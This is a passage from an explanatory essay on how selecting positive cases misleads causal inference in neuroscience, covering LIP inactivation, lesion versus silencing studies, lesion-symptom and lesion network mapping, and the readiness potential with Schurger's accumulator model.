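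Neurons in LIP gradually raised or lowered their firing while the monkey watched, and did so more steeply when the motion was stronger, as expected of cells that add up evidence for a decision. The researchers also computed *choice probability*, which measures how well a neuron's firing predicts the monkey's choice after accounting for the stimulus. A value of 0.5 means no relation. The average was 0.70 in LIP and 0.54 in MT.

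The recordings covered both choices, so the cases were not selected because a particular choice occurred. On this evidence, LIP looks much more important to the decision than MT.

The researchers then injected muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, and confirmed with electrodes that nearby cells had stopped firing. In six sessions with MT silenced, the monkeys' sensitivity to the direction of motion fell by 68.5%. It recovered when the researchers moved the stimulus to a part of the visual field that the silenced cells don't normally respond to, so drowsiness did not explain the drop. In 21 sessions with LIP silenced, sensitivity fell by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and the monkeys' choices did not shift towards either side.

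The injections into LIP were strong enough to affect a different task, in which the monkeys freely chose between two remembered targets. The monkeys chose the target on the side opposite the injection less often, and their eye movements to that side became less accurate. Katz and colleagues concluded that the decision-related signals in LIP were not critical for decisions in the original task and might reflect a secondary process. They allowed that other areas working in parallel might make LIP unnecessary in such tasks.

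Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues pursued that possibility in *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (2022). They mapped the relevant part of LIP in four monkeys and inactivated about one and a half times the volume of cortex that Katz and colleagues had. Two monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two targets had appeared first. This time all four were biased against the side opposite the inactivated area during the first 100 trials. The bias then faded and had almost gone by trial 500, although the neurons were still silent. In the three monkeys that received muscimol, the bias was also weaker in later sessions.

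The monkeys had evidently found another way to make the decision. At the end of the experiment, two of them were given a simple choice between treats and still strongly preferred the one on the unaffected side, so the inactivation was still working. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that "causation does not imply necessity". Averaging over a long session would have hidden the early effect.

Katz and colleagues looked for compensation within and across sessions and found no sign of it. Jeurissen and colleagues suspect that the smaller injections left enough of LIP working for the neighbouring tissue to take over faster. This is plausible, since *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* reports that sparing part of a target area can preserve some aspects of a behaviour. But it remains a conjecture about another group's monkeys, and the tasks also differed.

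The newer result doesn't fully restore the older account of LIP either. If LIP adds up evidence, one might expect silencing it to make monkeys worse at telling the directions apart. Silencing reliably changed their preference for one side, but its effect on sensitivity was inconsistent across animals. Jeurissen and colleagues reply that LIP in the other hemisphere was intact and represents the evidence for both options, so one should mainly expect a bias.

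Stimulation experiments had also suggested that LIP plays a causal role. An earlier study found that passing current through LIP neurons that represented one target made monkeys slightly more likely to choose it. A component with a backup could well behave this way, having an effect when switched on but little when switched off. But Katz and colleagues point out that current also excites connected areas, so the effect might not have come from LIP.

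### Skills that survive a lesion but not a silencing

Suddenly silencing a component can also exaggerate its importance. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) chose two brain areas that earlier lesion studies had found unnecessary for a learned skill, and temporarily silenced them.

The first skill was pressing a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart. Rats learn to do this with very consistent paw movements, and those that have mastered it still perform it when tested five to ten days after losing their motor cortex. Yet when the researchers injected muscimol into the motor cortex of five trained rats, performance dropped sharply and the movements became disorganised. They later destroyed the motor cortex of one of these rats, and ten days after the surgery it pressed the lever as well as ever.

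Weakly stimulating the motor cortex of five other rats with light also disrupted the skill, though the stimulation caused no visible movement at rest. So both silencing and stimulating the motor cortex impaired a behaviour that rats can perform without it.

The second skill was the courtship song of zebra finches, which requires a brain area called HVC. A smaller area, Nif, sends excitatory signals to HVC. Five birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang normally when they resumed singing two days later. Five birds with Nif silenced by the drug muscimol sang within about 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds or of adults without an HVC. The same dose injected slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, had no such effect, so the disruption probably wasn't caused by the drug leaking into HVC.

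The researchers then destroyed Nif on one side in freely moving birds while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was reliably back to normal by the second day, and HVC's activity during singing was back to normal by the third, apart from the drift expected in any such recording. Only four of the 11 birds had lost enough of Nif to be included in the main analysis, but birds with more damage to Nif tended to have a larger disturbance in HVC.

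HVC could evidently produce the song without Nif once it had adjusted to losing Nif's input. Such a disturbance in one area after damage to another is called *diaschisis*, and Barack and colleagues list it among the sources of error in experiments of this kind. Otchy and colleagues class Nif and the motor cortex as permissive for these skills, though these areas may well be instructive for other skills. For example, the rats need their motor cortex to learn the lever presses.

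Many neuroscientists would give the opposite explanation for the discrepancy, that temporary silencing shows what an area normally does, whereas an animal with a lesion has time to learn another method, which hides the area's role. Anderson and Sternberg, who cite Otchy and colleagues, warn that a harmless lesion shows only that an area is not essential, and that the area might still contribute. The experiments count against relearning in these two skills, because the animals recovered their own distinctive movements and songs without practising. The evidence is stronger for the finches, in which the researchers observed HVC fail and recover, than for the rats, in which they inferred a similar disturbance from behaviour alone.

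Jeurissen and colleagues treat the two problems as complementary. An effect of silencing an area doesn't prove that the area produces the behaviour, and the absence of an effect doesn't prove that it plays no part. The definition of PN refers to what would have happened "without the component", which is ambiguous in a brain because the effect of a loss can change over time. A finch that lost Nif a minute ago can't sing, but one that lost it last week can.

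### Switching on the wrong thing

Experiments that activate a component have their own version of this problem. In *Toward Standardized Guidelines for Investigating Neural Circuit Control of Behavior*, Lewis, Calipari and Siciliano (2021) describe how one of them nearly made the mistake of concluding that activating certain cells in the hippocampus of mice is sufficient to reduce aggression. The experimenter had genetically modified the cells so that a drug would activate them, and mice given the drug became less aggressive towards intruders than control mice.

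A chemical marker of recent activity then showed that cells throughout the hippocampus had been firing, a pattern typical of seizures. Videos of the tests confirmed that some of the mice were having mild seizures when they met the intruder. The drug had reduced aggression, probably by causing seizures that kept the mice from fighting.

PS concerns what would happen if the component became active as it normally does. Experimenters often drive it well beyond its normal activity, so their results may come from a state that the brain never enters by itself. Researchers who patch a direction into a language model face a similar difficulty, discussed in the section on language models.

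### Two experiments and one phrase

These complications bear on the dispute over calling a component "necessary and sufficient". The Yoshiharas object especially to the "and". Four equal sides and four equal angles are necessary and sufficient for a polygon to be a square, because a polygon is a square if and only if it has them. They argue that no such equivalence holds for genes or neurons, because a gene can be sufficient for a process without being necessary if another gene does the same job.

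Anderson and Sternberg reply that the phrase is shorthand for the results of different experiments, which allows for such a gene. It passes the test of sufficiency because boosting it makes the process happen to excess, or at a time or place where it normally wouldn't, but it fails the test of necessity because the process continues when the gene is disabled.

The distinction between PN and PS supports this reply, since the two tests concern different cases and can give very different results. It also shows that calling a region "necessary and sufficient" for a behaviour leaves out how often the behaviour disappeared, how often it could be induced, and in which cases anyone tried.

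Anderson and Sternberg see a further ambiguity in neuroscience. A geneticist disables and boosts the same gene, but a neuroscientist usually manipulates a whole population of neurons, and the effect of switching it off may depend on different neurons from the effect of switching it on. They suggest writing that the neurons are "necessary and also sufficient, as a population".

Gomez-Marin raises a more basic objection in *Causal circuit explanations of behavior*. Even flawless results from switching a circuit off and on establish only that changing the circuit changes a behaviour, and he thinks neuroscientists too readily conclude that the circuit explains it. He argues that a manipulation reproduces the behaviour in a setting the experimenter has arranged, and may not reveal the conditions under which it occurs naturally. He wants neuroscientists to develop a theory of behaviour itself alongside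 their studies of circuits.

Anderson and Sternberg give more weight to what happens to fields without such experiments. They write that cancer researchers spent decades studying changes in cell membranes and other correlates of the disease before genetic tests identified the genes that drive it. They call tests of necessity and sufficiency a first step, which is compatible with Gomez-Marin's view that an explanation requires more.

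In her essay in The Transmitter, Lindsay calls for researchers to treat behaviour as a process and use the results of manipulations to model the system that produces it, instead of attaching a label to each part. The finch experiments come closest to this. Otchy and colleagues simulated HVC as a chain of neurons that each trigger the next, removed the input from Nif, and let the neurons gradually become easier to excite. The simulated songs at first slowed down and often broke off early, then returned to normal, as the real birds' songs did.

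## If every patient with a deficit has the same damage, does that damage cause it?

Researchers can't destroy part of a healthy person's brain to see what happens, as Otchy and colleagues did with rats and finches, so those who study human abilities have relied heavily on strokes, which kill brain tissue by cutting off its blood supply. In the *lesion-overlap* method, they scan patients who share a deficit, trace each patient's damage onto a standard picture of the brain, and overlay the tracings. If nearly all the tracings cover the same spot, they conclude that damage there causes the deficit.

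These tracings are a sample of positive cases, so they give P(damage | deficit) but not P(deficit | damage).

### The insula and apraxia of speech

Nina Dronkers published one of the best-known results of this kind in 1996. She studied 25 people with chronic *apraxia of speech* after a stroke. People with this disorder know what they want to say and their muscles are not weak, but they can't reliably plan and coordinate the mouth and tongue movements to say it. All 25 had damage to one small part of the left insula, an area of cortex folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes. Dronkers concluded that this part is specialised for planning the movements of speech.

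In 2004 Argye Hillis and colleagues selected patients by their damage instead of their deficit. They took 40 consecutive patients whose acute stroke had damaged the left insula and 40 whose stroke had spared it, and recorded which had apraxia of speech.

| | Apraxia of speech | No apraxia of speech | Share with apraxia |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Insula damaged** | 14 | 26 | 35% |
| **Insula not damaged** | 17 | 23 | 42.5% |

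Apraxia was slightly less common in patients with insular damage than in those without it. The chi-squared statistic, which measures how far the patient counts depart from what we would expect if apraxia and the damage were unrelated, was 0.47. Chance alone produces a value at least that large about half the time. For Broca's area, in the left frontal cortex, the statistic was 46.4. Across the 80 patients, that is a correlation of about 0.76 between apraxia and trouble in Broca's area.

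The 17 patients with apraxia and an undamaged insula also show that insular damage is not necessary for the disorder, at least soon after a stroke.

All of Dronkers's patients could have had insular damage even though the insula seems not to matter, because strokes that affect speech often damage it too. The middle cerebral artery supplies both the insula and much of the cortex used for speech, and in one series 94% of strokes in this artery's territory had damaged the insula. If insular damage had nothing to do with apraxia, a group of 25 patients with apraxia after such strokes would all have insular damage about one time in five. At Hillis's rates, about 93% of patients with apraxia after such strokes would have a damaged insula, even though the damage did not make apraxia more likely.

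This explanation is incomplete because Dronkers also examined 19 stroke patients without apraxia, and the crucial part of the insula was intact in all of them. If each had had a 94% chance of damage to that part, it would be practically impossible for all 19 to have no damage there. The 94% also refers to damage anywhere in the insula, so the rate for one small part may be much lower.

Either damage to this part of the insula contributes to lasting apraxia, or the two groups had different kinds of stroke. The second is a serious possibility, because if apraxia lasts mainly after large strokes, and large strokes of the middle cerebral artery nearly always reach the insula, patients with lasting apraxia will have insular damage even if that damage doesn't contribute to the apraxia. Patients without apraxia may have had smaller strokes, or strokes of another artery. Matched controls for Dronkers's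 patients would be people with equally large strokes of the same artery who could still speak normally.

The two studies also differ in timing, since Hillis and colleagues tested patients soon after the stroke, while Dronkers tested patients whose deficits had persisted. Testing early may implicate an area that the brain can soon do without, as with the finches that lost Nif, while testing late may miss a role that other areas have since taken over. Both studies could be right if insular damage makes apraxia more likely to last but not more likely to appear.

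Hillis and colleagues also counted an area as dysfunctional if its blood flow was low, even if the tissue was still alive. This is reasonable, because neurons starved of blood can stop working before they die. An ordinary scan would show such tissue as intact, so tracings of dead tissue could have missed a malfunctioning Broca's area in patients like Dronkers's. But reduced flow doesn't always stop an area from working, and the strong result for Broca's area depends on assuming that it does.

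In 2019, Oscar Woolnough and colleagues recorded from electrodes that surgeons had placed inside the brains of 27 patients. The back of the insula became active after the patients had started to speak, and when they listened to speech or moved their mouths without speaking. The researchers found very little activity before speech began, and most of it was in the neighbouring frontal cortex. An area that plans speech ought to be active beforehand, so this counts against Dronkers's interpretation. The recordings don't establish what damage to the insula would do, because a stroke there might also cut nerve fibres beneath it that connect other speech areas.

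Cases of pure apraxia of speech, without the language problems that usually accompany it, are useful because the damage is often small. Neurologists have described such cases after strokes in the insula and after strokes that spared it. The insular cases are stronger evidence for the insula's role than large strokes are, because there is less other damage that could explain the disorder. The cases that spared the insula confirm that the disorder doesn't require insular damage. However, both groups still include only patients who have the disorder.

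On balance, the evidence favours Hillis's conclusion that insular damage is a poor predictor of apraxia soon after a stroke. It is less clear whether the damage contributes to lasting apraxia.

### Comparing patients at every point

*Voxel-based lesion-symptom mapping*, which Dronkers helped to introduce in 2003, includes the missing patients in the analysis. Researchers divide the brain scans into thousands of small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, they split the whole sample into patients with and without damage there, and test whether the two groups perform a task differently well. They then correct for the number of tests and mark the voxels where the difference remains significant.

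This fills all four cells of the table at every voxel, so an area no longer stands out just because most strokes damage it. But each test covers only one voxel, whereas a stroke damages many voxels together, in patterns that follow the arteries.

Suppose a deficit occurs whenever either of two areas, A or B, is damaged. A third area, V, lies between them and does nothing for the task, but strokes that reach A or B usually damage V as well. Among 100 patients:

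| Patients | Also have damage to V | Have the deficit |
|---|---|---|
| 30 with damage to A | 27 | 30 |
| 30 with damage to B | 27 | 30 |
| 40 with damage to neither | 4 | 0 |

The deficit occurs in 54 of the 58 patients with damage to V (93%) and 6 of the 42 without it (14%), a gap of 79 percentage points. The gap for A is only 57 points (100% with damage and 43% without), because many patients with an intact A have lost B. A voxel-by-voxel map would therefore show its strongest effect in V, the one area that plays no part in the deficit. Nobody selected these patients for the deficit, and collecting more of them in the same proportions would only make the wrong result more statistically significant.

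Mah and colleagues showed in 2014 that this is a problem in real strokes. They assembled scans of 581 patients, who had not been selected for any particular deficit, and simulated deficits for which they knew the critical area. The standard voxel-by-voxel analysis consistently misplaced that area. The size of the error depended on the area's true location, so researchers can't correct old maps without already knowing that location. Replication doesn't help either, because new patients' arteries are laid out in the same way.

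*Multivariate* methods consider damage to many areas at once. In the example, the ten patients who reveal the true pattern are the four who lost only V and have no deficit, and the six who lost A or B but kept V and have one. They are only a tenth of the sample, and a smaller study might include none. *Ground-truth validation of uni- and multivariate lesion inference approaches* compared the two kinds of method on simulated deficits. The methods that considered one area at a time identified several areas as causes even when only one was responsible, and adjusting for lesion size did not fix this. The multivariate methods were considerably more accurate.

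How well an analysis identifies the damage responsible for a deficit depends heavily on how it is done. In *Methodological Choices Strongly Modulate the Sensitivity and Specificity of Lesion-Symptom Mapping Analyses*, Moore, Rorden and colleagues used scans of 959 stroke survivors to run 384,780 analyses of simulated deficits, each with a different combination of plausible choices. Lenient choices, such as testing one voxel at a time and ignoring the size of the lesion, made an analysis more likely to find the true area but also more likely to mark many irrelevant voxels. They consider such choices legitimate when the aim is to miss nothing, provided researchers strictly limit the causal conclusions they draw.

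### From shared damage to shared connections

Patients with the same symptom can have damage in such different places that the tracings sometimes don't overlap at all. *Network localization of neurological symptoms from focal brain lesions* (2015) pointed out that a symptom may arise from an area connected to the damage rather than the damaged area itself. It introduced lesion network mapping as a way to look for such an area.

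The method uses scans of brain activity from about 1,000 healthy people, rather than from the patients themselves. These scans show how closely activity in each part of the brain rises and falls with activity in every other part. For each patient, researchers locate the damaged area in the healthy brains and map the areas connected to it, meaning those whose activity is correlated with its own. They then combine the patients' maps and keep the areas connected to most of the lesions, often at least 75% of them.

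Researchers have used the method to propose networks for depression, psychosis, addiction and many other conditions, and have suggested treating some of these conditions by stimulating the networks. By early 2026 there were more than 200 studies and at least seven clinical trials under way, according to The Transmitter's *Methodological flaw may upend network mapping tool*.

The usual form of the method applies the logic of lesion overlap to connections instead of damage. It finds what patients with a symptom have in common, but an area can be common to them because it is connected to almost everything. Suppose a hub, H, has a connection of strength 0.6 to each of P, Q and R, while the connections among those three have a strength of only 0.1. One disorder results from damage to P and Q, and another from damage to Q and R. Adding up the connections of P and Q gives H a score of 1.2 and R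 a score of 0.2. Adding up those of Q and R gives H a score of 1.2 again and P a score of 0.2. H scores highest on both maps, although none of the patients has damage there.

van den Heuvel, Libedinsky and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the methodological foundation of lesion network mapping*, showed that the full procedure is very nearly this simple sum. If C is the table of connections in healthy people, with one row for each area, then

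lesion network map = sum of the rows of C for the damaged areas

The short version took under ten seconds for 50 lesions, compared with 10 to 12 hours for standard software, and the two sets of maps correlated at 0.96 on average. If the lesions are scattered widely enough, adding up their rows of C gives almost the same result as adding up all the rows. That total shows how strongly connected each area is and contains no information about any disorder. In simulations, 20 to 25 scattered lesions, a typical number for such a study, gave maps that correlated with the total at more than 0.62.

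The published maps fit this account. The map for amnesia correlated at 0.80 with the map for psychosis. Areas such as the insula and the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobe) appeared in up to 74% of 102 published networks. The insula appears again in patients with very different problems, this time because of its connections rather than its blood supply.

For patients who had lost the sense of controlling their own actions, the researchers also moved the lesions to random places 1,000 times. The median correlation between the resulting maps and the original map was 0.75 or 0.84, depending on how they moved the lesions.

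Some of the critique's other numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Across all 102 networks, the average absolute correlation was 0.40, and two maps with that correlation share only 16% of their variance. In the maps whose lesion data were available, nine basic properties of C explained 93% of the variance, and van den Heuvel and colleagues conclude that the maps contain no substantive information about the disorders. But maps that combine the same nine patterns in different proportions can still differ, and the proportions might depend on the disorder.

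Comparing the maps with those of random lesions gives a stronger result. Of the 78 maps that van den Heuvel and colleagues could test this way, 70 did not reach even a lenient threshold of significance.

### What the method's defenders say

Shan Siddiqi and Michael Fox, two leading users of the method, replied that the critique had left out the *specificity test*, which compares the lesions behind one symptom with lesions from patients who have other conditions. They say they run this test routinely. Askham (2026) reports in *‘Overdue’ debate unfurls over neuroimaging method* that they reanalysed their own data after the critique appeared and found that their maps were specific to particular conditions. Aaron Boes, who helped develop the method, told The Transmitter that its convergence on the typical pattern of connections was a known problem that researchers can address with well-matched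 comparison groups.

In principle, comparing patients who have the symptom with patients who have other conditions is the right remedy, because the second group provides the negative cases. If lesions of every kind connect to a hub, those connections will be equally common in both groups, and the comparison will show little difference.

van den Heuvel and colleagues had discussed the specificity test, however, and think that it adds little. A large mixture of other patients' lesions produces roughly the map of overall connectedness, so the test only asks whether a symptom's map departs from that. They simulated about 500,000 lesions and applied the usual thresholds. Groups of lesions that overlapped only slightly passed the combined tests 64% of the time, and groups with somewhat more overlap passed 97% of the time.

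These simulations show that passing the test is weak evidence for a *network*. The test can detect that the lesions lie close together, which simple lesion mapping would also have found, and then report everything connected to that place. It can still be useful, because if lesions cluster somewhere in patients with a symptom but not in patients without it, that is information about the symptom.

Researchers had not always made clear how they ran these tests. Fox told Askham that his group had never published a clear "methodological cookbook" and that a reader could easily miss the importance of specificity testing. František Váša, a neuroscientist who has not used the method, thinks each camp is partly right.

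Another way to defend the method is to show that its maps predict which new patients will have a symptom, since a map that merely reflected hubs should do badly at this. Boes says his laboratory often finds that the maps improve such predictions, but Váša points to a 2020 study in which the method failed to predict stroke patients' deficits from their lesions.

### Random lesions as the comparison

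Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust lesion network mapping reveals genuine symptom-specific networks*, changed the method to give each area its own threshold. They moved the lesions to random places in the brain 10,000 times, keeping their sizes, shapes and amount of overlap the same. They kept an area only if the real lesions connected to it more consistently than the random ones did. In the example above, H would drop out, because any two lesions among P, Q and R give it the same score of 1.2.

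| Lesions | Number | Areas that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Visual deficits | 40 | Visual cortex and the relay that supplies it |
| Amnesia | 43 | Hippocampus and cingulate cortex |
| Stuttering | 20 | Putamen, a structure deep in the brain |
| Migraine | 11 | None |
| Mixture from ten datasets | 100 | None |
| Synthetic, at random locations | 100 | None |

The last two rows are the most reassuring. Before the correction, these mixed and synthetic lesions also produced areas of high overlap, which would have looked like a finding. The mixed lesions matter particularly because real lesions do not fall at random. Strokes follow arteries, so a comparison with random locations could mistake the usual pattern of strokes for the cause of a symptom. The mixed lesions yielded nothing after the correction, which suggests that this was not a large problem here, although patients with similar strokes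 and no symptom would provide a better check.

The migraine result is harder to interpret. The 11 "lesions" were locations where a meta-analysis had found less grey matter in people with migraine, not damage in 11 patients. The test was also very strict, because an area survived only if none of the 10,000 random maps exceeded the real one there. With only 11 locations, a genuine network might well fail. So the published migraine network has lost its support, but the test doesn't show that no such network exists.

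These results also do not flatly contradict the 70 failures out of 78, because eight maps passed in that analysis and Cui and colleagues placed random lesions differently. Their main text also gives separate results for only six of their ten conditions, and these do not include addiction, one of the networks that van den Heuvel and colleagues criticised most. Together, the two papers suggest that the method can find something real for some symptoms, particularly those such as blindness and amnesia whose anatomy was already well known, but that many of the published networks would fail a proper comparison.

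Cui and colleagues also compared two forms of *anosognosia*, a lack of awareness of one's own deficit. They studied 95 patients who were unaware of a problem with movement and 24 who were unaware of a problem with vision. They subtracted what the two groups' maps had in common from each map. What remained was mainly in the motor system for the first group and the visual system for the second.

This comparison is closer than one with a mixture of unrelated patients, but everyone in it is unaware of their deficit. The differences between the groups may reflect the paralysis and the blindness themselves, and what they share might reflect something other than unawareness. A matched control for a patient who is unaware of their paralysis would be a paralysed patient who is aware of it.

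Some researchers now use more than one comparison. *A lesion-derived brain network of somatic symptoms for transdiagnostic individual application* compared the networks of 21 patients with bodily symptoms to those of 97 lesions that had not caused such symptoms, and separately to networks from random locations. The first comparison controls for where lesions usually occur, and the second for how the brain is connected.

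Even a map that passes both tests consists of correlations measured in healthy people. *From Lesion Network Mapping in Humans to Causal Circuit Validation in Animals* (Hirabayashi, 2026) notes that such a map can't show which part of the network produces the symptom, or whether a treatment should activate that part or inhibit it. Hirabayashi proposes treating the maps as lists of candidates and manipulating particular areas, cells and connections in animals to test these candidates before trying them in patients.

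Fox argues that the most important test is whether the maps help patients, which the clinical trials are examining. A successful trial would show that stimulating the chosen target works. To show that the map identified the right target for that disorder, a trial would also have to compare the chosen target with another, ideally a hub that the method picks out for nearly every condition.

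## Does brain activity that always precedes a movement predict it?

Studies of voluntary movement select the moments that led up to a movement. To obtain the readiness potential, researchers align recordings to the start of each movement and average them, which discards every stretch in which no movement followed.

Averaging the recordings largely cancels out activity unrelated to the movement, because that activity is positive in some recordings and negative in others. The average retains activity that tends to occur at the same time before each movement.

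The average also hides differences between movements. Suppose the voltage jumped abruptly at a random moment in the 1.5 seconds before each movement. The average would be a smooth ramp, although no single recording contained one. Schurger, Hu and colleagues write that we don't know whether the readiness potential exists in single trials or only appears when researchers average them.

### Libet's inference

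In 1983 Benjamin Libet used the readiness potential to time decisions. He asked people to flex their fingers or wrist whenever they felt like it while watching a dot move quickly around a clock face. After each movement, they reported where the dot had been when they first felt the urge to move. *Lost in time* (2015), which includes a replication, reports that the readiness potential in Libet's experiment began on average 500 milliseconds before the movement and 350 milliseconds before the reported intention.

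Libet reasoned that a conscious intention can't cause something that started before it. He took the readiness potential to be the brain preparing to move and concluded that the initiation of a voluntary act "can and usually does begin unconsciously". Many neuroscientists have since argued that our brains decide before we do and that we therefore lack free will.

If the reported times are accurate, Libet was right that the urge did not start the rise in voltage. His assumption that the brain had already decided to move when the rise began is weaker. Schurger, Hu and colleagues call this the *early-decision* account. On a *late-decision* account, the brain commits to moving only in the last fraction of a second before the movement, after the rise has begun. Both accounts predict a rise before every movement, so it is hard to tell them apart from recordings of movements alone.

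Libet's timings also depend on when the readiness potential starts to rise, which is hard to define because the potential often steepens gradually, with no clear starting point. *Lost in time* reports that with one method of finding the onset, one participant's intention came before the readiness potential, the reverse of Libet's order.

### How random fluctuations can produce a ramp

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, offered a late-decision account that they could test quantitatively. Scientists often model a decision as a running total of evidence that triggers a response when it reaches a threshold. In Libet's task, participants have no evidence about when to move and are instructed not to plan. Schurger and colleagues proposed that the brain still uses this mechanism, but that it mostly adds up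 its own random activity.

Their model is called a *leaky stochastic accumulator*. It has one quantity, *x*, which stands for activity in the motor system. At each small time step Δt, *x* changes by

Δx = (I − kx)Δt + cξ√Δt

*I* is a constant push towards moving, reflecting the participant's knowledge that the task requires a movement fairly soon. *kx* is a leak, which drains activity faster when there is more of it. ξ is a new random number at each step, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero, and *c* sets the size of this noise. In the model, the participant is committed to moving once *x* reaches a threshold. The researchers place this point about 150 milliseconds before the button press and attribute later activity to carrying out the movement.

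They fixed *c* at 0.1 and chose the other values so that the model's waiting times matched how long participants waited before moving. The best fit was *I* = 0.11, *k* = 0.5 and a threshold of 0.298.

Each run starts with *x* at zero. The push raises *x* until the leak balances it at *I*/*k*, or 0.22. Without noise, *x* would stay there and never reach the threshold of 0.298. Noise makes it fluctuate around 0.22 with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so it eventually reaches the threshold, and a movement follows.

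The ramp appears because *x* is *autocorrelated*: it changes slowly, so its value now resembles its value a moment ago. With these parameters, the correlation is 0.61 between values one second apart and 0.37 between values two seconds apart. If *x* is unusually high now, it was therefore probably somewhat high a second ago.

Suppose we let *x* run on without interruption and pick out the moments when it equals 0.298. The average value *s* seconds before those moments is

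0.22 + (0.298 − 0.22) × e^(−0.5s)

| Time before reaching the threshold | Average activity |
|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 0.231 |
| 2 seconds | 0.249 |
| 1 second | 0.267 |
| 0.5 seconds | 0.281 |
| 0 seconds | 0.298 |

The average curves upwards to the threshold, although the equation stays the same throughout. The same formula describes the seconds afterwards, when activity on average falls back to 0.22. The curve results entirely from selecting moments when *x* was high and averaging the activity around them. A single run may rise, fall and rise again before it reaches the threshold, and need not contain any point at which a rise "began".

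In the published simulations, each run ends the first time *x* reaches the threshold. This excludes runs in which *x* had already been above it, so the average rises more steeply than in the table.

Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene fitted their model to the waiting times, then used the same parameters to predict the shape of the readiness potential. From 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds before the movement, the simulated curve accounted for 96% of the variation in the real one. This is a better test than fitting the curve directly, because they hadn't chosen the parameters to match it. They left two of their 16 participants out of this analysis because they could not find a readiness potential in them. So even the claim that it always precedes movement holds only for averages over groups.

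The model also suggests why researchers have found similar build-ups before spontaneous movements in animals as different as monkeys and crayfish. A crayfish presumably plans very differently from a person, but slow fluctuations occur in both nervous systems.

### How much of the work does the noise do?

Critics objected in 2023 that the constant push dominates the model, not the noise. The fitted values partly support this objection. The push alone carries activity to 0.22, about three quarters of the way to the threshold. The equation gives an average wait of about six seconds, but without the push the noise would take nearly three minutes on average to reach the threshold.

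But without the noise, this version of the model would never produce a movement. The push makes a movement likely within seconds, and the noise largely determines when it happens.

The push also contributes to the ramp. Activity starts each trial at zero and takes several seconds to approach 0.22. The push alone would raise it to 0.17 in the first three seconds. If the participant moves early in a trial, part of the rise before the movement is this predictable climb, so chance does not explain the whole ramp.

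Schurger (2018), in *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time*, revised the model. In the original, each random number is independent of the previous one, but noise in real brains is autocorrelated, so Schurger used autocorrelated noise instead. Schurger also considered that scalp electrodes might pick up the noise entering the accumulator rather than the running total. The revised model fit best with *I* = 0.1, *k* = 0.6 and a threshold of 0.1256.

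Taken at face value, these numbers strengthen the objection. Even without noise, the push would now carry activity towards 0.167, and activity would cross the threshold after about 2.3 seconds, triggering a movement. However, the push can't directly produce the ramp in this version, because the simulated readiness potential is the average of the noise alone.

The revised model predicted that the shape of the readiness potential would depend on how long participants had waited, and that they would report an earlier urge to move after longer waits. Schurger found both effects in the recordings from the 2012 study. This supports the revised model, but data from new participants would have been a more independent test.

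Recordings from single neurons provide some further support. Schurger describes a study of rats that could give up waiting for a large reward and take a smaller one immediately. Some neurons in an area similar to the human premotor cortex fired steadily, at rates related to how long the rat would wait, like the inputs to an accumulator. Others increased their firing to a fixed level just as the rat gave up, like the accumulator's output.

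### Interrupting people who are waiting to move

If the late-decision account is correct, the motor system should drift towards and away from the threshold all the time, even when no movement follows. To test this, Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene had participants perform Libet's task as before, but on some trials interrupted them at random with a click. When participants heard it, they had to press the button as fast as they could.

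The researchers reasoned that people would respond faster if their brain activity happened to be close to the threshold when the click came. They therefore expected the fastest third of responses, but not the slowest third, to follow a slow rise in negative voltage that began before the click.

In 13 participants, the voltage in the half-second before the click was more negative when the response was fast. Participants could not have been preparing for the click, because they didn't know when it would come. They might have been about to move anyway, so the researchers asked them to say "coincidence" when this happened and excluded those trials, about 4% of them all. Fast responses were also no more common late in a trial than early, which is evidence against the explanation that readiness builds up while people wait.

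The experiment examined moments that earlier studies had discarded, and found that the voltage at the same electrodes varied in a way related to movement. It didn't establish that these variations also start spontaneous movements. For example, greater alertness could change the voltage and make people respond faster to a click without triggering a spontaneous movement. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene write that they have shown what the readiness potential could be, but haven't proved that this explanation is correct.

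Other late-decision accounts don't need an accumulator. One is based on slow waves in the cortex, which make the motor system slightly easier to excite at some phases than at others. If people tend to move during the favourable phase, averaging brain activity backwards from their movements will again produce a slow rise. In another, participants repeatedly rehearse the movement in their heads and move when a rehearsal coincides with a favourable fluctuation.

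### A reliable antecedent can be a poor predictor

A component of brain activity is a *reliable antecedent* of a movement if it nearly always comes before the movement, which requires a high P(component | behaviour). It is a *good predictor* if the movement nearly always follows it, which requires a high P(behaviour | component). The averaged readiness potential bears only on P(component | behaviour).

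Suppose a participant moves every 20 seconds, a typical interval in Kornhuber and Deecke's task. If we divide the recording into half-second windows, one window in 40 comes just before a movement. A detector might respond to 90% of these windows and 10% of the rest. For each movement, it would give an average of 0.9 correct alarms and 3.9 false ones, so a movement would follow only 19% of its alarms.

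This problem arises with devices built to detect from brain activity that someone is about to move. Schurger, Hu and colleagues report that early attempts to do this in real time with scalp recordings did only modestly better than chance. A possible explanation, based on the accumulator model, is that activity often approaches the threshold and then falls back, so a device that responds to slow rises will respond to many of these near misses.

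If the rise in brain activity is a commitment to move, a real rise should seldom occur without a movement, unless the person changes their mind. To test this, researchers need recordings in which no movement followed. The early-decision account could be right even if detection is imperfect, since noise at the scalp can hide a real signal.

### Searching for the rise when nobody moves

In a 2020 study, Travers, Khalighinejad, Schurger and Haggard searched such recordings for stretches that resembled the averaged readiness potential, either in how the voltage changed over time or in how it was distributed across the scalp. The recordings came from an earlier experiment in which participants could move when they chose on some trials and were not allowed to move voluntarily on others.

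Most trials contained several matches that didn't lead directly to a movement. A late-decision account would predict this, but the matches were just as common on trials where voluntary movements were not allowed as on trials that ended in one. Stretches of the recording that matched the template's time course also tended to match its pattern across the scalp poorly, and vice versa. The researchers also found matches when they ran the same search on artificial noise with the autocorrelation typical of scalp recordings.

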